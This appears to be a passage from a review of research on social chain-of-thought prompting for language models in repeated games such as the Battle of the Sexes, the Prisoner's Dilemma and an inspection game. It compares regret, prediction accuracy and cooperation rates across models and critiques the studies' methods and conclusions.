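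| Prompt or player | Correct predictions | Regret if it followed them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 84.6% | 1.247 | 1.391 |
| Ordinary chain-of-thought | 77.7% | 1.835 | 2.475 |
| Chain-of-thought with three worked examples | 88.3% | 0.997 | 0.526 |
| SCoT, prediction from a question | 85.1% | 1.138 | 1.613 |
| SCoT, prediction from an unfinished sentence | 88.9% | 0.795 | 3.437 |
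| Told the partner's true move | – | 0 | 1.343 |
| Simple learning program | 98.7% | 0.088 | 0.211 |

A player who fails to match loses 10 or 7 points depending on the partner, or 8.5 on average. Llama-3's regret of 1.391 with only a plain question therefore means it failed to match in roughly 16% of rounds. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting raised the failure rate to about 29%. The rate was about 19% for SCoT with a question, which is not clearly different from the rate for the plain question, and about 40% for SCoT with an unfinished sentence.

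The version of SCoT with the more accurate predictions thus led to much worse play. Its predictions were wrong in only 11% of rounds, so Llama-3 must have chosen a different letter from the one it predicted in at least 29%. GPT-4, by contrast, may have matched its partners simply by repeating the letter it had predicted.

When the prompt stated the partner's true move, Llama-3 still failed to match it in about 16% of rounds, so better predictions would not have solved the problem. Adding an instruction to maximize its points reduced this to about 9%. The learning program, which started without knowing the payoffs, failed in only 2% or 3%.

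The most successful prompt gave Llama-3 three examples of good reasoning. In one, a player sees that the other player has always picked J, predicts J again, and works out that J is the best response and earns 10 points. Like SCoT, this example includes a prediction of the other player's move, but it also shows how to choose a move based on that prediction. Worked examples did not always help, though. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, adding them to chain-of-thought prompting raised Llama-3's regret from 0.892 to 2.773.

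SCoT did little for two Mistral models in the same game. When the models were asked for predictions, Mixtral 8x7B's regret rose slightly, from 2.518 to 2.557. Mistral Large 2's regret fell slightly, from 1.955 to 1.724, although it predicted 95% of moves correctly and could have reduced its regret to 0.42 by following its predictions.

The better method also depends on the model. Against a partner that copied the model's last move, ordinary chain-of-thought prompting cut Mistral Large 2's regret from 2.167 to 0.223, while SCoT only cut it to 2.021. With Llama-3, both methods increased regret, from 1.377 to 4.468 with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and to 2.448 with SCoT.

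### Lower regret in the Prisoner's Dilemma

SCoT looks better in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With predictions obtained by asking a question, it cut Llama-3's regret against partners that never change their move from 0.996 to 0.550, while ordinary chain-of-thought prompting only cut it to 0.892. These partners can't reward cooperation or punish defection, so the best possible play is to defect in every round. Cooperating earns 2 or 5 points less per round than defecting, depending on the partner. If the average difference is 3.5 points, the fall in regret means Llama-3 went from cooperating in about 28% of rounds to about 16%.

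In GPT-4's games with people, SCoT slightly increased joint cooperation. Riemer and colleagues' results may differ partly because their prompt asked the model which option was "best to choose for you". The partners also differed, since people can cooperate in return. When Llama-3 played against a partner that copied its last move, which rewards cooperation, SCoT left the model's regret almost unchanged (2.770 without SCoT and 2.759 with it).

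### The inspection game

SCoT raised payoffs much more in a game where being predictable lowers a player's payoff. In the inspection game, an employee chooses to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models play the employee for 150 rounds. Their equations and results imply that the employee earns 50 points for working when the employer inspects or shirking when the employer doesn't, and nothing otherwise.

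The employer was a program that tracked how often the employee worked and accounted for how its own moves affected what the employee expected. Each model played about 50 games with each prompt and was shown only the ten most recent rounds. Sohail and colleagues ran 100 games with GPT-5 but did not give it SCoT because it is a reasoning model and already reasons before answering. They also tested 67 people.

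| Player | Points per round without SCoT | Points per round with SCoT | Accuracy of SCoT predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | – |
| People | 27.3 | – | – |

Two of the three models that Sohail and colleagues tested gained from SCoT without predicting the opponent's moves better than chance. Sohail and colleagues conclude that SCoT helps by improving the models' reasoning about what the opponent will do, but this result means that can't be the full explanation.

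A simpler explanation is that SCoT made the models less predictable. An employee who decides whether to work by tossing a coin earns 25 points per round on average, whatever the employer does, because the coin picks the move that earns points half the time. Without SCoT, all three models earned less than that. DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%, so the employer could gain by inspecting most of the time. With SCoT, these figures rose to 39.6% and 46.6%.

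DeepSeek gained 7.1 points, and it would have gained 7.0 if coin flips had replaced its predictions. GPT-4.1 gained 9.3 points. Coin flips would have given it 6.5 of those, so only the other 2.8 required predictions that were better than chance. Gemini would have scored higher with coin flips than with its own predictions, but it still scored higher with those predictions than it had before.

The models also changed their moves more often with SCoT. DeepSeek switched between working and shirking after 0.4% of rounds without SCoT and 39.3% with it. GPT-4.1 went from 4.4% to 69.6%. Across the eight groups of players, those that switched more tended to earn more (*r* = 0.735). But more switching didn't always lead to much higher earnings, since people earned nearly as much as GPT-4.1 did with SCoT while switching after only 45.5% of rounds.

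### Who turned the prediction into a move?

In this game, a player who always chooses the best response to its prediction earns points exactly when the prediction is right. With SCoT, Gemini earned points in 45% of rounds, DeepSeek in 50% and GPT-4.1 in 56%. These rates are in line with the accuracy of each model's predictions, so the models seem to have chosen the best response to nearly every prediction. Llama-3 behaved very differently in the Battle of the Sexes.

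It is unclear whether the models chose their own moves. The methods section describes a model that predicts the employer's choice "before making their choice", which suggests that the model made both the prediction and the move. But a figure caption describes the prediction as "then used to select the corresponding rational choice", which could mean that a script picked the move. If so, the experiment tests the models' predictions but not their ability to act on them.

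### Mixed results in rock-paper-scissors

Sohail and colleagues also had DeepSeek play 40-round games of rock-paper-scissors, with and without SCoT, against programs at three levels of sophistication. The simplest responded only to past moves, and each higher level reasoned one step further about the other player.

SCoT did not detectably change DeepSeek's average score (*p* = 0.477). DeepSeek scored fewer points per round against more sophisticated opponents, and the drop for each extra level of sophistication was 0.233 points without SCoT and 0.116 with it. Since the averages were about the same, SCoT probably helped against the most sophisticated opponent and hurt against the simplest.

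Sohail and colleagues compared the models' choices with several theories of how players learn. DeepSeek's play without SCoT best fitted a theory in which players adjust how many steps ahead they reason to suit the opponent. With SCoT, it best fitted one in which players estimate how often the opponent makes each move and respond to that. So SCoT seems to have made DeepSeek's reasoning simpler in this game. In the inspection game, SCoT had the opposite effect, moving DeepSeek from repeating whatever had worked to tracking the employer's choices.

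### Why one-step prediction can't sustain cooperation

Kang treats SCoT as a one-step method, in which a player always chooses the best response to its latest prediction. He proves that players who do this eventually come close to an equilibrium of the single-round game. In such an equilibrium, neither player could earn more in that round by changing only their own move.

In the Battle of the Sexes, both players choosing football is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing ballet. One-step players should therefore learn to coordinate. Turn-taking is also consistent with the theorem, because the players' choices form an equilibrium in each round, but the theorem gives no reason to expect turn-taking rather than football every time.

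In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only single-round equilibrium is for both to defect. Cooperation can still be worthwhile in a game without a known end. Against a partner who never forgives a defection, cooperating earns 8 points a round, while defecting earns 10 once and 5 from then on. If a player values each round at λ times the one before, cooperating is at least as good when

8 ≥ 10(1 − λ) + 5λ

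which means that λ must be at least 0.4. But a one-step player never makes this comparison, so it defects.

The theorem assumes that the players' predictions become accurate and that the players act on them. Real models may not meet these conditions, and Llama-3 failed the second even when it knew its partner's move. The theorem also describes what happens eventually in an endless game, so it doesn't conflict with a small rise in cooperation over ten rounds. Kang's assumptions exclude games in which no pair of fixed moves is stable, such as rock-paper-scissors and the inspection game.

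Kang tested the theory by having Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open reasoning model, play against itself in five repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and games about marketing promotions. It played in three ways: with a plain prompt, with SCoT and with a method that looks further ahead. In the third, the model picks from a fixed list the strategy its opponent seems to be following, then simulates future rounds to find which of its own strategies would do best against it.

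Kang expected SCoT to reach single-round equilibria often but generally fail to sustain outcomes that depend on future rounds. He expected the longer-horizon method to succeed at both, and he reports that the simulations confirmed these predictions. However, the longer-horizon method also gives the model a ready-made list of strategies, which SCoT doesn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looking ahead.

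### Do reasoning models still need the prompt?

Recent models can take future rounds into account without social chain-of-thought prompting. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games with prompts structured like those of Akata and colleagues. The models wrote out some reasoning before choosing but did not have to predict the other player's move. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10, when its partner could no longer retaliate.

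Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. That difference is far larger than the slight rise SCoT produced when GPT-4 played people, so the choice of model can evidently matter much more than this prompt.

The models differed much less in coordination games, with success rates between 62% and 85%. These rates cover six games, only two of which are versions of the Battle of the Sexes. Another is matching pennies, where one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, so even perfect players would match only half the time. The rates therefore don't show how well recent models would do against an alternating partner.

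Riemer and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on reasoning models in the Battle of the Sexes. They tested a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Without SCoT, its regret was 0.126 against unchanging partners, lower than the learning program's 0.211, and 0.045 against partners that copied its last move. The comparison with Llama-3 isn't exact, because its prompts used the games' usual option names instead of the neutral letters used with Llama-3.

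This model often played better than it would have by following its own predictions. In rock-paper-scissors against unchanging partners, only 64% of its predictions were correct. Its regret was 0.074, but would have been 0.544 if it had responded to those predictions. SCoT could therefore make such a model play worse by having it choose right after making a poor prediction.

It also had clear weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, its regret rose to 0.906 when the partner always played the move that would have beaten its last one. It also did badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner that copied its last move. The reported regret of 4.789 must be an error, though, because defecting throughout would lose only about 3 points per round.

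GPT-5 also did well without SCoT. In the inspection game, it earned nearly as much as GPT-4.1 did with the prompt, and neither model's earnings differed significantly from people's. In rock-paper-scissors, it outscored both people and DeepSeek at every level of opponent, and its scores rose as the opponents became more sophisticated. Reasoning models can play these games well without SCoT, but neither Riemer and colleagues nor Sohail and colleagues tested whether adding it would improve the models' play further.
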